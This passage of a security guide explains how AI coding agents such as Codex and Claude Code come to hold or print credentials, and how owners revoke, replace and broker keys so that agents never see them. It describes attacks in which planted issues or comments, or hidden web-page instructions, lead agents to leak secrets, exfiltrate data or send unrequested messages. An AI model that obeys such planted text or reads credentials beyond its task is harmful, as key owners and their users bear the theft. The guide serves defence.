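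If Hermes has no working login of its own for OpenAI or Anthropic, by default it uses the ones that Codex and Claude Code have saved in the user's home folder. It can read their credential files without any attack because the programs share the same permissions. Keeping commands from reading these files requires a sandbox rule or a separate user account.

Shell startup files could also restore a credential variable after the policy has removed it. Many developers export credentials in `~/.zprofile` or a similar file, which a login shell reads when it starts. By default, Codex lets the model request a login shell. Setting `allow_login_shell` to `false` makes Codex reject these requests.

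Codex may also save the environment to disk. Vaughan wrote in July 2026 that Codex runs the user's startup file when a session begins, writes the exported variables to a plain text file under `~/.codex/shell_snapshots/`, and replays them for later commands so that the user's shortcuts and settings work. It left out only `PWD` and `OLDPWD`, which record the current and previous folders, so exported API keys were saved too. On some Macs, the startup file fetched credentials from a password manager, so starting the agent triggered fingerprint prompts.

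A user reported the problem on 3 July, and a second report eight days later proposed a filter for credential-like names. Vaughan was still waiting for a fix on 20 July. Vaughan expects the environment policy to keep the saved credentials out of commands, but also says that Codex replays the snapshot into every subprocess. It is unclear whether the replay comes after the filtering, which would restore the removed variables. Users can avoid the problem either way by setting `shell_snapshot = false` under `[features]` and deleting the old snapshots. Vaughan also suggests restricting the folder to its owner, which stops other accounts from reading the snapshots but doesn't stop the agent.

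### Sessions that are already running

Because each program works from its own copy of the environment variables, correcting the configuration fixes only the programs that start later. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, for example, each Claude Code cloud session copies the environment's variables once, when it starts, and any command in the session can read them. If the user deletes a key from the configuration, sessions that are already running keep it.

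Archiving the environment doesn't help, because it only prevents new sessions from starting there and existing ones continue to work. Anthropic offers no way to delete an environment, so the user has to end each session that started before the change. If an administrator shares the environment with the whole organisation, those sessions may belong to dozens of people, all of whom could read the key.

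Anthropic advises against putting credentials in these variables because its cloud environments have no dedicated store for secrets. GitHub tokens don't need one, since a proxy holds them outside the session. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes configured secrets available while a setup script installs the project's software, then removes them before the agent begins work. This helps with a password that only the installation needs, provided the script doesn't write it to a file, but not with a test that has to log in to a database.

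On the user's own machine, Claude Code reads the shell's variables only at launch. If the user changes a variable in one of its settings files and saves the file, a running session adopts the new value, but if the user deletes the line, the session keeps the old value until the next launch. A developer who removes an exposed key from `settings.json` could easily assume that it's gone while the running session still has it.

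As a stopgap, someone who can't restart immediately can set the variable to an empty string in the settings file. Anthropic suggests this for unwanted variables, and subprocesses then inherit the empty value. A running session picks up changed values, so this should keep the key out of commands started afterward, but a test server that is already running still has it.

### The order for stopping and restarting

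The source of the variable has to come first, or each restarted program will simply pick up the old key again. After that, the safest order is to stop the programs that start others before the programs they started:

1. Remove the key from every place that supplies it to new programs, such as shell startup files, agent settings, service definitions and cloud environments.
2. Stop any service manager that restarts the agent automatically, and then the agent. An agent that is still running may replace a stopped tool server with a new one that has the old key.
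3. Look for programs that outlived the agent, such as test servers and background jobs, and stop those too.
4. Quit the terminal or editor that started the agent. A code editor's built-in terminal usually inherits from the editor, so opening a new tab there brings the key back. The same goes for tmux, which keeps terminal sessions alive in the background after the window has closed.
5. Delete saved copies of the environment, including Codex's shell snapshots.
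6. Open a new terminal and check that the variable is gone.
7. Start the agent, and have it run the same check.

The check should not print the value. `printenv STRIPE_KEY > /dev/null && echo present` is safe to run through the agent because it prints only the word "present" if the variable exists, and nothing if it doesn't. The check should be run both there and in the terminal, because a settings file or startup file can add the variable after the terminal has started the agent.

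It's best to start a new conversation at this point, because resuming the old one would bring back any key that an earlier command printed.

### Agents in automated build systems

Build systems run a series of commands whenever someone changes a project, typically to test it and publish the result. Operators often use environment variables to supply the credentials these commands need, including tokens that can release software to the public. More and more projects also run a coding agent in their build systems, for example to sort bug reports, and often nobody is watching when it runs a command.

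At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex running in build systems. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged obtained secrets from the vendors' own repositories, with the agents in their default configurations. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* adds that an attacker could run commands on the build machine and tamper with the software supply chain.

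| Product | Fix |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic released several patches and assigned the identifier CVE-2026-54316 |
| Gemini CLI (CVE-2026-12537) | Update Gemini CLI to 0.39.1 or later, and its GitHub build action to 0.1.22 or later |
| Codex | Operators have to change their build workflows |

The Gemini versions come from PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)*, which also notes that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Novee published. eSecurity Planet credits all three vendors with mitigations, while ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026) reports that OpenAI issued no product update for Codex. Both can be true if OpenAI's mitigation was advice. Either way, a team that runs Codex in its builds can't rely on an upgrade and has to review the workflow itself.

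Patches close the holes that Meged found, but the damage from the next one will depend partly on which credentials the agent's process has inherited. When a job runs code from the repository, OpenAI advises operators to set `CODEX_API_KEY` for a single run of Codex, not for the whole job. A job-wide variable reaches every step, including tests and installation scripts that Codex didn't start, and Codex's environment policy has no effect on those.

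For commands that Codex starts, Vaughan recommends setting `inherit = "none"` in build systems and supplying `PATH`, `HOME` and a few other harmless variables through `set`. Anthropic's GitHub action for Claude Code turns on subprocess scrubbing automatically if the operator lets people without write access to the repository trigger the agent. Otherwise, operators have to turn it on themselves.

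## Revoking and replacing an exposed credential

Revoking a credential disables all its copies, including any that nobody has found, because a service normally checks its records each time someone presents the credential. Deleting files and restarting programs removes only the copies that someone has found.

Closing the place where a credential was exposed does not revoke the credential. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes a search for credentials in Docker registries (stores of packaged software) left open to the internet. About 18% of the registries went offline within weeks, but in several cases the credentials found in them still worked afterwards.

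### How soon a revoked key stops working

A large service keeps its records on many servers, and a revocation takes time to reach them all. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, a 2026 study by Leon for the security company Aikido, measured this delay. In each of ten trials, Leon created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The last successful request came about 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, so a thief whose request fails may succeed by trying again.

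Google's deletion dialog told users that the key could no longer make requests, and Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix". Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working in about a minute, and its service account keys, which are meant for programs, in about five seconds. The long delay is therefore specific to one type of key, and Google's size doesn't make it unavoidable. Leon advises assuming that deleting a key of this type takes 30 minutes, and watching its traffic during that time.

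According to *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), an access token can be self-contained, so that the service holding the data can check it without asking the authorization server that issued it. The authorization server can revoke such a token, but the revocation won't reach the service unless the two have some extra way to communicate. Many systems rely on short token lifetimes instead.

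### The order of the response

Suppose an agent debugging a file upload has printed an access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The owner's response would normally go in this order:

1. Stop the agent sessions and other programs that hold the key.
2. Identify the key without printing it again.
3. List what it can reach.
4. Revoke it, or move its users to a new key and then revoke it.
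5. Look for tokens, accounts and permissions that somebody created with it.
6. Review its use since the first exposure.
7. Clean up the remaining copies.

An AWS access key has an ID and a secret part, and the owner can find the key in the account by its ID alone. An ID that begins with `AKIA` belongs to a long-term key, according to AWS's *Remediating potentially compromised Amazon credentials*. Many other services list keys by name or by their last few characters. For an SSH key, running `ssh-keygen -lf` on the public key file prints a short fingerprint, which the owner can safely compare with the server's records.

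What an exposed key can reach depends on its permissions. Kruse's *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key* distinguishes root keys, which give access to everything in the account, from user keys, which carry one user's permissions. The post is more than ten years old, but AWS still sends customers to it. A list of what the key can reach should also include any credentials stored in the systems it opens. GitGuardian cites the Uber breach as an example of one secret leading to scripts that contained more secrets.

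The fifth step is easy to miss. A long-term AWS key can be used to obtain temporary credentials that last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, and Kruse warns that these keep working after the key is replaced. If the owner can delete the user the key belongs to, the temporary credentials stop working too. Otherwise, the owner can attach a policy that denies requests made with temporary credentials issued before a given time, or one that denies all requests from that user for 36 hours.

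Intruders also create access that remains after the original key is revoked. Datadog, a monitoring company, investigated an attacker who had started from a long-term AWS key and used temporary credentials to create new users and roles. The attacker also allowed an outside AWS account to assume a role in the victim's environment.

It's best to make or repeat this check after the revocation, because a thief may create something just before the credential stops working. Leon mentions earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted AWS keys kept working for about four seconds, long enough to create new credentials.

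The review of past use should start from the date of the earliest known copy, such as the first transcript or commit that contains the key, not the day somebody noticed it. Under a runbook from Britain's Ministry of Justice, staff filter CloudTrail, AWS's record of account activity, by access key ID. The owner's programs will appear there too, so the useful signs of misuse are unfamiliar network addresses, odd hours and actions those programs never take. If the service doesn't record every read, an empty log is weak evidence that nobody used the key.

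Requests made with any deleted key appear together in Google's records as `apikey:UNKNOWN`, so an investigator can't easily tell a thief's failed attempts with the exposed key from those of a forgotten program using another deleted key.

Removing the copies comes last because a revoked credential can no longer be used to log in to anything. GitGuardian points out that even a revoked credential shows an intruder which systems an organisation uses, so it treats rewriting a repository's history as an optional step. Revoking one credential doesn't disable any others in the same transcript, though.

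### Revoking before the replacement is ready

According to Kruse, how soon to disable an exposed key depends on what the key can do. If it can read and change sensitive data, the owner may want to disable it promptly and accept that some programs will fail. If it can only read data that the owner meant to publish, the owner can create a new key, move the programs to it and then disable the old one. If the key could alter important records, the owner also has to check them for changes and restore a trustworthy copy from a backup.

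Revoking the key immediately is safer when there is any sign of misuse, when strangers could have read the key, or when it can do something irreversible, such as send money or publish software. In other cases, a short overlap between the old and new keys prevents an outage, but the exposed key keeps working until the overlap ends. The owner should set a deadline before starting, since the migration can easily stall if a forgotten program still uses the old key.

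If an issuer lets owners either disable or delete a key, disabling it first is better. Both stop a thief from using the key, but the owner can turn a disabled key back on if a critical system unexpectedly stops. The risk is that a colleague trying to fix an outage could also restore the exposed key, which Google allows even for deleted API keys.

Reporting a key can also revoke it sooner than the owner expects. GitHub revokes the tokens that people report to it, so its *Secret scanning* (2024) suggests replacing a token before reporting it so that workflows don't break.

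When AWS finds a customer's key in public, it attaches a quarantine policy that blocks certain actions an intruder might use to create resources or get at data. The key continues to work for managing existing resources, which avoids shutting down the customer's systems, but the customer still has to replace it. AWS won't normally do this for a key that is only in an agent's transcript, but the owner can do something similar by removing permissions that the programs using the key don't need.

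If AWS also detects activity in the account, it tells the owner to replace and delete every access key, including those that were never exposed, according to a notice on Columbia University's *AWS API Key Compromised* page. It also warns of possible suspension after five days without action. An intruder who has been inside the account may have obtained or created other keys, so replacing only the exposed key might not end the intruder's access.

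### Passwords

Changing a password stops new logins with the old one but may not end sessions that are already open. Under the IETF's RFC 9700, a server may revoke refresh tokens when a user changes a password, but it doesn't have to. The owner should also use any option to sign out all devices. Databases can behave similarly. For example, PostgreSQL doesn't disconnect users when an administrator changes their password, so someone has to end those connections separately.

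An account usually has one password at a time, so the old and new passwords usually can't both work while programs are being switched over. A database administrator can get around this by creating a second user with the same permissions, moving the programs to it one at a time and then disabling the first user. If people have used the exposed password elsewhere, they have to change it there too.

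### Access and refresh tokens

If an agent has printed both an access token and its refresh token, the refresh token is the one to revoke first. Under the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, every server that offers revocation must support it for refresh tokens and should support it for access tokens. A server that can revoke access tokens should also cancel them when the refresh token from the same authorisation is revoked. But it doesn't have to cancel the refresh token when a user revokes only the access token, so a thief may still be able to obtain a new access token.

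Some servers cancel more than the token they receive. If Connect2id's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint* receives any of the program's tokens for a user, it cancels all of them.

Under the standard, a server accepts a revocation request only from the program to which it issued the token, and that program may have to prove its identity. A user who finds a token in a transcript may therefore have to disconnect the program through the account's settings page. The server also returns the same success code for an invalid token as for one it has just revoked. This is sensible for ordinary programs, since an invalid token needs no revoking, but a user who accidentally pastes in a truncated token will see a success code even though the full token still works.

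Automatically replacing refresh tokens at each use, as described earlier, doesn't remove the need to revoke an exposed token. Replacement reveals a theft only when the thief and the rightful program both present the same token. If the developer has stopped using the program, that won't happen, and the thief can keep refreshing. An inactivity limit doesn't help either, because the thief's requests count as activity.

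Revocation can also depend on the server's settings. Django OAuth Toolkit, a library for building authorization servers, replaces refresh tokens by default, according to its *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice* page. However, the server revokes the whole family of related tokens after a replay only if the operator has turned on a separate setting, `REFRESH_TOKEN_REUSE_PROTECTION`.

### SSH and certificate keys

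An ordinary SSH key has no issuer to contact. A server accepts the key because the matching public key is on a list, usually in the file `~/.ssh/authorized_keys`. To replace the key, the owner creates a new pair, adds the new public key to each server, tests the login and removes the old public key. Deleting the private key or changing its passphrase affects only the owner's copy, so a stolen copy will still work on any server where the owner forgets to remove the old public key. Existing connections can also stay open after the old key is removed. While editing the list, the owner should look for unfamiliar public keys, since an intruder can add one to get back in.

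A website's certificate ties its name to a public key, and browsers trust it because a certificate authority has signed it. If the private key is exposed, the owner has to create a new key pair, get a certificate for it and ask the authority to revoke the old one. If the owner renewed the certificate with the same key, anyone who had copied the key could still use it. Revocation also depends on other people's software checking for it. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, says that plans for recovering from a compromise should include policies that require such checks.

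Owners often ignore warnings about leaked private keys. In research with Google, GitGuardian compared a million leaked keys with public records of certificates and matched 4.5% of the keys to certificates that browsers would trust. About half of the matched keys belonged to a certificate that was valid when the key leaked. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 warning emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. It then contacted the certificate authorities, which revoked all the certificates that were still valid.

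### Code-signing, decryption and cryptocurrency keys

A thief with a code-signing key can make malicious software appear to come from the key's owner. Revoking the associated certificate helps with later signatures, but Barker and Barker warn that everything the key has ever signed becomes suspect. Independent evidence of when something was signed can restore trust in some of it. In their example, a recipient gets a signed message on day 1 and learns that the key was compromised on day 15. The recipient may still trust the message if it never left their possession. A trusted timestamp can serve the same purpose for a software release.

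The cut-off for trusting signatures should be the earliest date the key could have been exposed. The skill that wrote a Mac developer's private key to `/tmp` could have exposed it weeks before anyone looked, so a signature from those weeks is weak evidence that the developer signed the release. The developer would have to check releases from that period against known good source code, sign them again with a new key and tell users which ones to trust.

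Decryption keys need a different procedure because the owner may still need them. According to Barker and Barker, the owner must revoke the compromised key and stop encrypting new data with it, but may keep using it under controlled conditions to read existing data. The owner then needs to re-encrypt stored files under a new key, which protects any files the thief hasn't copied yet. A thief who has already captured encrypted messages can still read them with the old key.

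Normally, no one can revoke the key to an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet. The owner has to create a new wallet, preferably on a machine the agent has never used, and move the money there before a thief takes it. This comes before reviewing the logs and nearly everything else, because a completed transfer usually can't be reversed. The old key will still control the old address, so any money sent there later is at risk. If the exposed value is a recovery phrase, from which wallet software calculates many keys, the owner has to empty every address that depends on it.

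### What remains after revocation

Revoking a credential doesn't take back stolen data or undo changes that somebody has already made with it. A deleted database can be restored only from a backup. According to Docker, the s1ngularity attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Revoking the tokens would not have made the repositories private again or undone the exposure of the credentials in them.

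The attack also left other owners with many secrets to revoke. Docker cites GitGuardian's count of 2,349 distinct stolen secrets, more than 1,100 of which still worked when GitGuardian analysed them. Owners had to revoke each one separately at the service that accepted it.

### The usable window

The usable window is the time from a credential's exposure to its revocation or expiry, whichever comes first:

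usable window = earlier of (revocation, expiry) − exposure

It measures how long someone could have used the credential, whether or not anyone did. The table gives this time for three credentials that an agent exposes on the day they are issued. In each case, the owner finds the exposure after 30 days and responds two hours later.

| Credential | What closes the window | Usable window |
|---|---|---|
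| API key with no expiry date | Revocation | 30 days and 2 hours |
| One-hour access token | Expiry | 1 hour |
| One-hour access token stored beside its refresh token | Revocation of the refresh token | 30 days and 2 hours, plus up to 1 hour |

The API key's exposure window totals 722 hours. Responding in one hour instead of two would shorten it by about 0.14%. Finding the exposure sooner would help far more, as would an expiry date. A key that lasted one day would have limited the window to 24 hours. The two-hour response time still matters because it is the only part of the window that the owner can change after discovering the exposure.

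The one-hour token had expired 29 days and 23 hours before the owner found it, so there is nothing left to revoke. The owner should still review activity from the hour it was valid, since a program can copy a lot of data in that time. If the token had been self-contained, even revoking it quickly might not have stopped it from working any sooner.

In the third case, a thief could have used the refresh token to obtain 720 consecutive one-hour access tokens over the 30 days. This assumes that the refresh token hasn't expired and that the server would accept it from the thief. If the server can't revoke access tokens, the thief could have access for up to an extra hour, because they may have obtained an access token just before losing the refresh token.

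Other derived credentials extend the window in the same way. A thief who obtained a 36-hour AWS credential moments before the owner deleted the original key could keep using it until it expired, unless the owner also blocked temporary credentials. For an older Google key, the window is about half an hour longer because the deletion takes that long to take effect.

### Leaked credentials that still work years later

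In practice, exposed credentials often keep working for years. GitGuardian searches public GitHub for leaked credentials and, where it can, tests whether they work. Of those it confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. (SC Media's account, cited earlier, puts the 64% in 2025.)

According to GitGuardian, 66% of credentials leaked in 2023 are still valid, compared with 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. More recent leaks have had less time to get fixed. Each year covers a different set of credentials, so the figures don't show exactly how fast owners act. But they fit the same pattern, in which most owners who revoke a credential do so early and the rest never do.

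The 64% covers only credentials that worked when GitGuardian first tested them, not everything that leaked in 2022. It also leaves out credentials that GitGuardian can't test automatically, which by its count include 46% of the critical ones. The report doesn't give the number of credentials in the retest. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid credentials are inherently low-impact, such as tokens for test environments, so some owners may have left theirs in place deliberately.

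The report ends by offering a free trial and a demonstration of GitGuardian's products, and a high figure helps sell them. But retesting old keys is straightforward, and Radware, which sells different products, found that 60% of the testable keys from its instruction files worked.

Many of the owners have probably been warned. GitGuardian emails the author of a public commit when it detects a secret there, and it sent 2.5 million such alerts in 2025. It says owners don't act because replacing a credential can break things. The same key may be in build systems, several repositories and packaged software, and if no one knows the full list, leaving the key active is the only option certain not to cause an immediate outage.

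### Whether every exposure requires a new credential

GitHub's *Resolving alerts from secret scanning* page tells owners to consider a secret compromised once anyone has committed it to a repository. GitGuardian applies the same rule to private repositories, and AWS advises customers to replace potentially compromised keys immediately. The owner can rarely prove that nobody has read a credential, and the credential still works while they investigate. A fixed rule also guards against wishful thinking by the person who caused the exposure.

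Others first consider what the credential can reach, who could have read it, how long those readers will keep it, and what replacing it would break. GitGuardian also supports this approach. Its incident guide says that replacing the secret should not be the first step, and that downtime can cost more than the leak. Its documentation has a slower procedure for lower-risk secrets, which ends with revocation. Both procedures include revocation, so GitGuardian's advice differs mainly in how soon to revoke, and it doesn't go as far as the claim that some exposed credentials need no replacement.

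Suppose a user pastes into a prompt the password for a test database that runs on the user's laptop, accepts connections only from that laptop and contains only invented customers. Under a strict rule of replacing every exposed credential, the user would have to change the password, which might take two minutes. But a thief would need access to the laptop to use the password, and would gain only invented data. Leaving it alone is reasonable, provided that nobody has used it anywhere else or copied real data into the database. A key for the test version of an online service needs more care, because it may work from anywhere and a thief could use it to spend money or open real accounts.

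Strictness about such keys also has a drawback. GitGuardian argues that teams waste time replacing low-risk credentials while more serious ones accumulate. A team with 200 exposed local passwords and one exposed production key should replace the production key first.

The second test is a production key for a payment service that has reached a model provider, as in the earlier example of a pasted key. The model provider's contract forbids training on the key and requires deletion after 30 days. This supports the weighing approach, because the only outside reader is a company that already handles the customer's source code under contract and will soon delete its copy. But the contract can't protect the key from an intruder who breaks into the provider's systems during those 30 days, which supports the strict approach.

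Suppose revoking the key tonight would stop payments for an hour and cost $20,000, while misuse would cost $2 million. Revoking tonight instead of next week is worthwhile only if the chance of misuse during that week is above 1%. That chance is probably lower for a reputable provider with no known breach, so the company can reasonably prepare the replacement first.

Never replacing the key is much harder to justify. If the old and new keys overlap for a planned period, there may be no outage, and the cost might fall to $500 of staff time. The replacement then pays for itself if it prevents a 0.025% chance of misuse over the key's remaining life, which could be years. A key exposed to a coding agent is also seldom "seen only by the provider", because the developer's own transcript normally contains it too. The company should therefore replace the key within days, and revoke it at once if the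 logs contain a request that nobody can explain.

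## Giving the agent access without showing it the new credential

A developer who revokes an exposed payment key and pastes the replacement into the same `.env` file will probably have to revoke the replacement too. The next time the agent investigates a failed payment, it may open the file or print its environment again and expose the new key.

The agent still has to call the payment service, but it doesn't need to read the key to do so. A separate service called a credential broker can hold the key and make or sign requests for the agent.

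### Four ways to give access

Brokers come in two main forms. An injecting proxy adds the credential to the agent's ordinary web requests and forwards them. An action broker offers a fixed list of operations, such as looking up an order. The table compares both with giving the agent a credential directly.

| Arrangement | What the agent can read | What the agent can do | What a copied transcript may give a thief |
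|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the environment | The key | Everything the key allows | A working key |
| Short-lived, narrow token | The token | What the token's scope allows, until it expires | A token that works for minutes or hours |
| Injecting proxy | A placeholder, or nothing | Everything the key allows, unless the proxy blocks it | A placeholder |
| Action broker | The available actions and their results | Only those actions | The results |

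Hiding a credential and limiting it are separate protections. A proxy that holds an administrator's key keeps the key secret, but an agent using the proxy may still be able to delete every customer record. A one-hour token for looking up orders can do far less damage, even though the agent can read and print it. An operator can combine the two protections by giving the proxy a limited token.

### One request through a proxy

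Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines on the developer's computer, the host. According to Docker's *Security model*, the agent has full control inside its virtual machine, including administrator rights, but can't reach anything on the host that the developer hasn't shared. The credentials stay on the host, where a proxy adds them to outgoing requests.

Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how this works. For example, a developer can store a key for `api.example.com` and link it to the variable `API_KEY` and the request header `X-Api-Key`. When a test in the sandbox calls the service, the real key never enters the sandbox:

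| Step | Inside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The sandbox starts | `API_KEY` contains a random placeholder that begins with `sbx-cs-` | The operating system's keychain holds the real key |
| 2. The test sends an HTTPS request | The `X-Api-Key` header contains the placeholder | The key is still in the keychain |
| 3. The proxy intercepts the request | The test waits | The proxy checks the host and header, then replaces the placeholder with the real key |
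| 4. The proxy forwards the request | The test waits | The real key travels to the service over an encrypted connection |
| 5. The service replies | The test waits | The proxy searches the reply for the key and masks any copy it recognises |
| 6. The proxy passes on the reply | The test receives the data it asked for | The real key remains in the keychain |

If the test prints its environment or the whole request, only the placeholder enters the context and the transcript. The service would reject the placeholder if anyone tried to use a copy.

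For services that Docker supports directly, such as OpenAI and GitHub, the developer only has to store the key. The sandbox contains a fixed string such as `proxy-managed`, and the proxy overwrites the authentication header.

A proxy has to decrypt an HTTPS request before it can change a header, then encrypt the request again before forwarding it. According to Anthropic's guide to secure deployment, the proxy must run outside the agent's container, the agent's system must trust the proxy's certificate, and programs must send their traffic through the proxy.

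*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a similar arrangement. A sandboxed program asked GitHub for its user details. The program put no authentication header in the request, but GitHub returned an authenticated identity. The researchers found no key in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, in the process's environment file under `/proc` or at 12 common locations for credential files. All 16 probes had the expected result.

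A writer for DZone checked Docker Sandboxes while an agent repaired a broken server deployment. The agent made dozens of authenticated calls to Anthropic in five minutes, and a search of its environment for words such as "token" and "password" found nothing. The probes show that an agent can work normally without a readable key, but there were too few to rule out a flaw in either sandbox.

### GitHub access in Claude Code's cloud sessions

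Anthropic uses a proxy to give Claude Code's cloud sessions access to GitHub. Each session runs in its own virtual machine, and the user's GitHub credentials stay encrypted on Anthropic's servers. The virtual machine receives a separate, short-lived credential that Anthropic says is valid only for that session. When the agent runs `git push`, Git sends the session credential to the proxy, which verifies it, replaces it with the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

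GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, normally reads its token from the variable `GH_TOKEN`. In these sessions, Anthropic sets that variable and `GITHUB_TOKEN` to the text `proxy-injected`. The command `gh api` still works because the proxy replaces the placeholder with the actual token in outgoing requests. A script that needs the actual token for another purpose will fail.

Adding a real token to the environment's settings to fix such a script removes the protection. Claude Code passes that token into the virtual machine unchanged, and anyone who uses the environment can read it.

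The proxy also restricts what the agent can do. It accepts API requests only for repositories attached to the session, and it rejects attempts to delete a branch or push a tag. It doesn't limit which branches a push can update, so Anthropic tells users to set branch protection rules on GitHub. An earlier description by Anthropic said the proxy verifies, for example, that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch. A team that relied on that description could have left its main branch unprotected.

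For other services, Anthropic's cloud environments now have a dedicated secrets store, which earlier documentation said they lacked. A user can save a key as a "network secret" and list the hosts that may receive it. Anthropic's proxy adds the key to a request after it leaves the virtual machine, and nobody can view the key once it is saved. Every session in the environment can use the secret, whoever started it. Archiving the environment leaves the secret attached to running sessions, so the user has to delete it separately.

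Neither arrangement removes a key that is already in the project. For instance, if a repository has no GitHub remote, Claude Code can upload the repository from the user's computer to the cloud session. On macOS and Linux, the upload leaves out uncommitted changes to tracked files with names like `.env`, but the session still receives the committed version. On Windows, the upload includes those changes as well.

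### Brokers that perform named actions

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents in GitHub's build system, doesn't let the agent write to GitHub directly. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent runs in a container with no secrets. A proxy holds the model's key, and a separate gateway holds the credentials for tool servers.

The agent can read the repository through a read-only tool server. To open an issue or a pull request (a proposed change to the code), it submits the operation to a "safe outputs" server, which stores it. After the agent exits, GitHub's software checks the stored operations and carries out those that pass.

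GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), still a working draft in October, describes a gateway between an agent that can only read and a separate environment with permission to write. The workflow's author chooses which operations to allow and how many, such as at most three pull requests per run. Checks on the agent's output can also remove web addresses and secrets from the text.

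If a malicious comment persuades the agent to delete the repository, the agent can't do so through the broker, which has no delete action. The agent could still open three misleading pull requests, and GitHub warns that even an agent without secrets can do harm by posting spam or offensive links.

The main drawback is reduced flexibility, since somebody has to define each action in advance. Delaying the writes also prevents some useful work. If GitHub creates the pull request only after the agent exits, the agent can't wait for the automated tests and fix a failure in the same run.

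A custom tool can perform an action for the agent without showing it the credential. In Anthropic's example, a tool server takes Git commands from the agent and forwards them to a service outside the agent's container, which adds the credential and contacts the repository. This doesn't require decrypting the agent's web traffic. The tool's design determines how much the agent can do. A tool that accepts any SQL query and runs it as the database administrator hides the password but puts almost no limits on what the agent can do to the database.

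### Misuse without the key

An injecting proxy gives an agent as much power over a service as the key would, unless the operator adds limits. *Inject Secrets into a Sandbox with a proxy Sidecar*, a guide from the cloud computing company Modal, says that the sandbox never receives the key but "can make as many calls as it likes".

In the reported Antigravity incident, a proxy could have kept the Telegram bot tokens out of the terminal, but it would still have forwarded the unrequested messages unless it had a rule against them.

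*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, places a proxy with all the credentials in a separate container beside each agent. The design limits where requests can go, how many can be sent and how much data each can contain. An attacker who takes control of the agent can use the proxy but can't copy the credentials, so the operator can end the attacker's access by shutting down the proxy, without replacing every credential.

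A proxy can also let an agent read data but not change it. An NVIDIA tutorial configures the company's OpenShell sandbox to allow requests that read from GitHub's API and block those that change anything. When Claude Code tries to write a file to a repository, the proxy denies the request and records the reason.

Read-only access still lets an agent copy data. Docker warns that its default list of allowed sites includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI. An agent that follows hidden instructions on a web page could read customer records through the proxy and send them to an attacker's account on an allowed site. The operator can reduce this risk by removing sites the task doesn't need.

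Docker can connect Claude Code in a sandbox to the developer's browser without revealing the login token. According to Docker's *Claude Code* page, turning this feature off blocks new connections but leaves existing ones open, so the developer has to end those separately.

### Credentials in replies

Some services repeat a request's headers in their error messages, which could bring the real key back into the sandbox. When Docker's proxy inserts a custom secret (the kind in the `API_KEY` example), it searches the reply for the real value and three common encodings of it, and masks any match.

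Docker says this search can't guarantee that the secret stays hidden. It doesn't cover WebSocket messages, and it can miss a key that the service has split between two fields. It also doesn't apply to keys for services that Docker supports directly. Masking can make a reply unreadable to the program that requested it. The proxy returns an error if it receives only part of a reply or can't decode it.

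A reply may also contain a new credential. For example, if an agent uses an AWS key to request temporary credentials, the reply contains values that the proxy has never held and can't match. The proxy has to block such requests or replace the new credentials with placeholders. Docker normally uses placeholders for OAuth logins, but its `passthrough` setting sends the real tokens into the sandbox.

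### Requests that miss the proxy

An HTTP proxy can't add a password to a connection that uses another protocol, such as PostgreSQL's, so this method doesn't work for the password in a PostgreSQL `DATABASE_URL`. The developer could instead create a database user with access to a few tables, or write a tool that runs approved queries.

Even web requests can bypass the proxy. Anthropic notes that the `fetch()` function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores the usual proxy settings by default. Docker says its sandboxes have more than one route for outgoing traffic, and only the "forward proxy" adds credentials for AI services.

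The request then usually fails, either because the network blocks the direct connection, as in Modal's example, or because the service receives a placeholder and rejects it. If the developer then puts the real key in the sandbox to get the program working, the key is exposed. Docker warns users not to put keys in prompts or in files in the sandbox.

Docker's proxy adds credentials only to encrypted requests. It forwards unencrypted requests without removing any credential the program supplied, so a real key in the sandbox could cross the network in readable form.

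Git connections over SSH need a different broker. By default, Docker lets the sandbox contact the developer's SSH agent, the helper program that `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` points to. The private keys stay on the host, but programs in the sandbox can use them to log in to any server that accepts them and that the sandbox's network rules allow. Developers who don't need this can turn it off with the `ssh.agentForwardingEnabled` setting.

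### Helpers under the same user account

A broker offers much less protection if it runs under the same user account as the agent, because the agent may be able to read the broker's settings file, environment variables or memory. Many tool servers have this problem because their keys are in configuration files that the agent can open.

In GitHub's build system, all the steps of a job normally share one virtual machine, so any program on that machine could read the keys for tool servers from environment variables and settings files. GitHub therefore put the agent in one container and the gateway that holds these keys in another.

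The weakness is older than coding agents. *(The Futility of) Keeping Secrets from Yourself* (2023) argues that a program can't protect a secret from an attacker on the same computer. For instance, malware running in a user's account can decrypt the browser's saved passwords because it can access the user's encryption key.

Moving the agent into a virtual machine helps only if the developer doesn't share the folder that holds the credentials. On Linux without a keychain, Docker saves secrets in a file under the developer's home folder and warns that any program that can read the file can retrieve them. A developer who shared the whole home folder with the virtual machine could expose that file to the agent.

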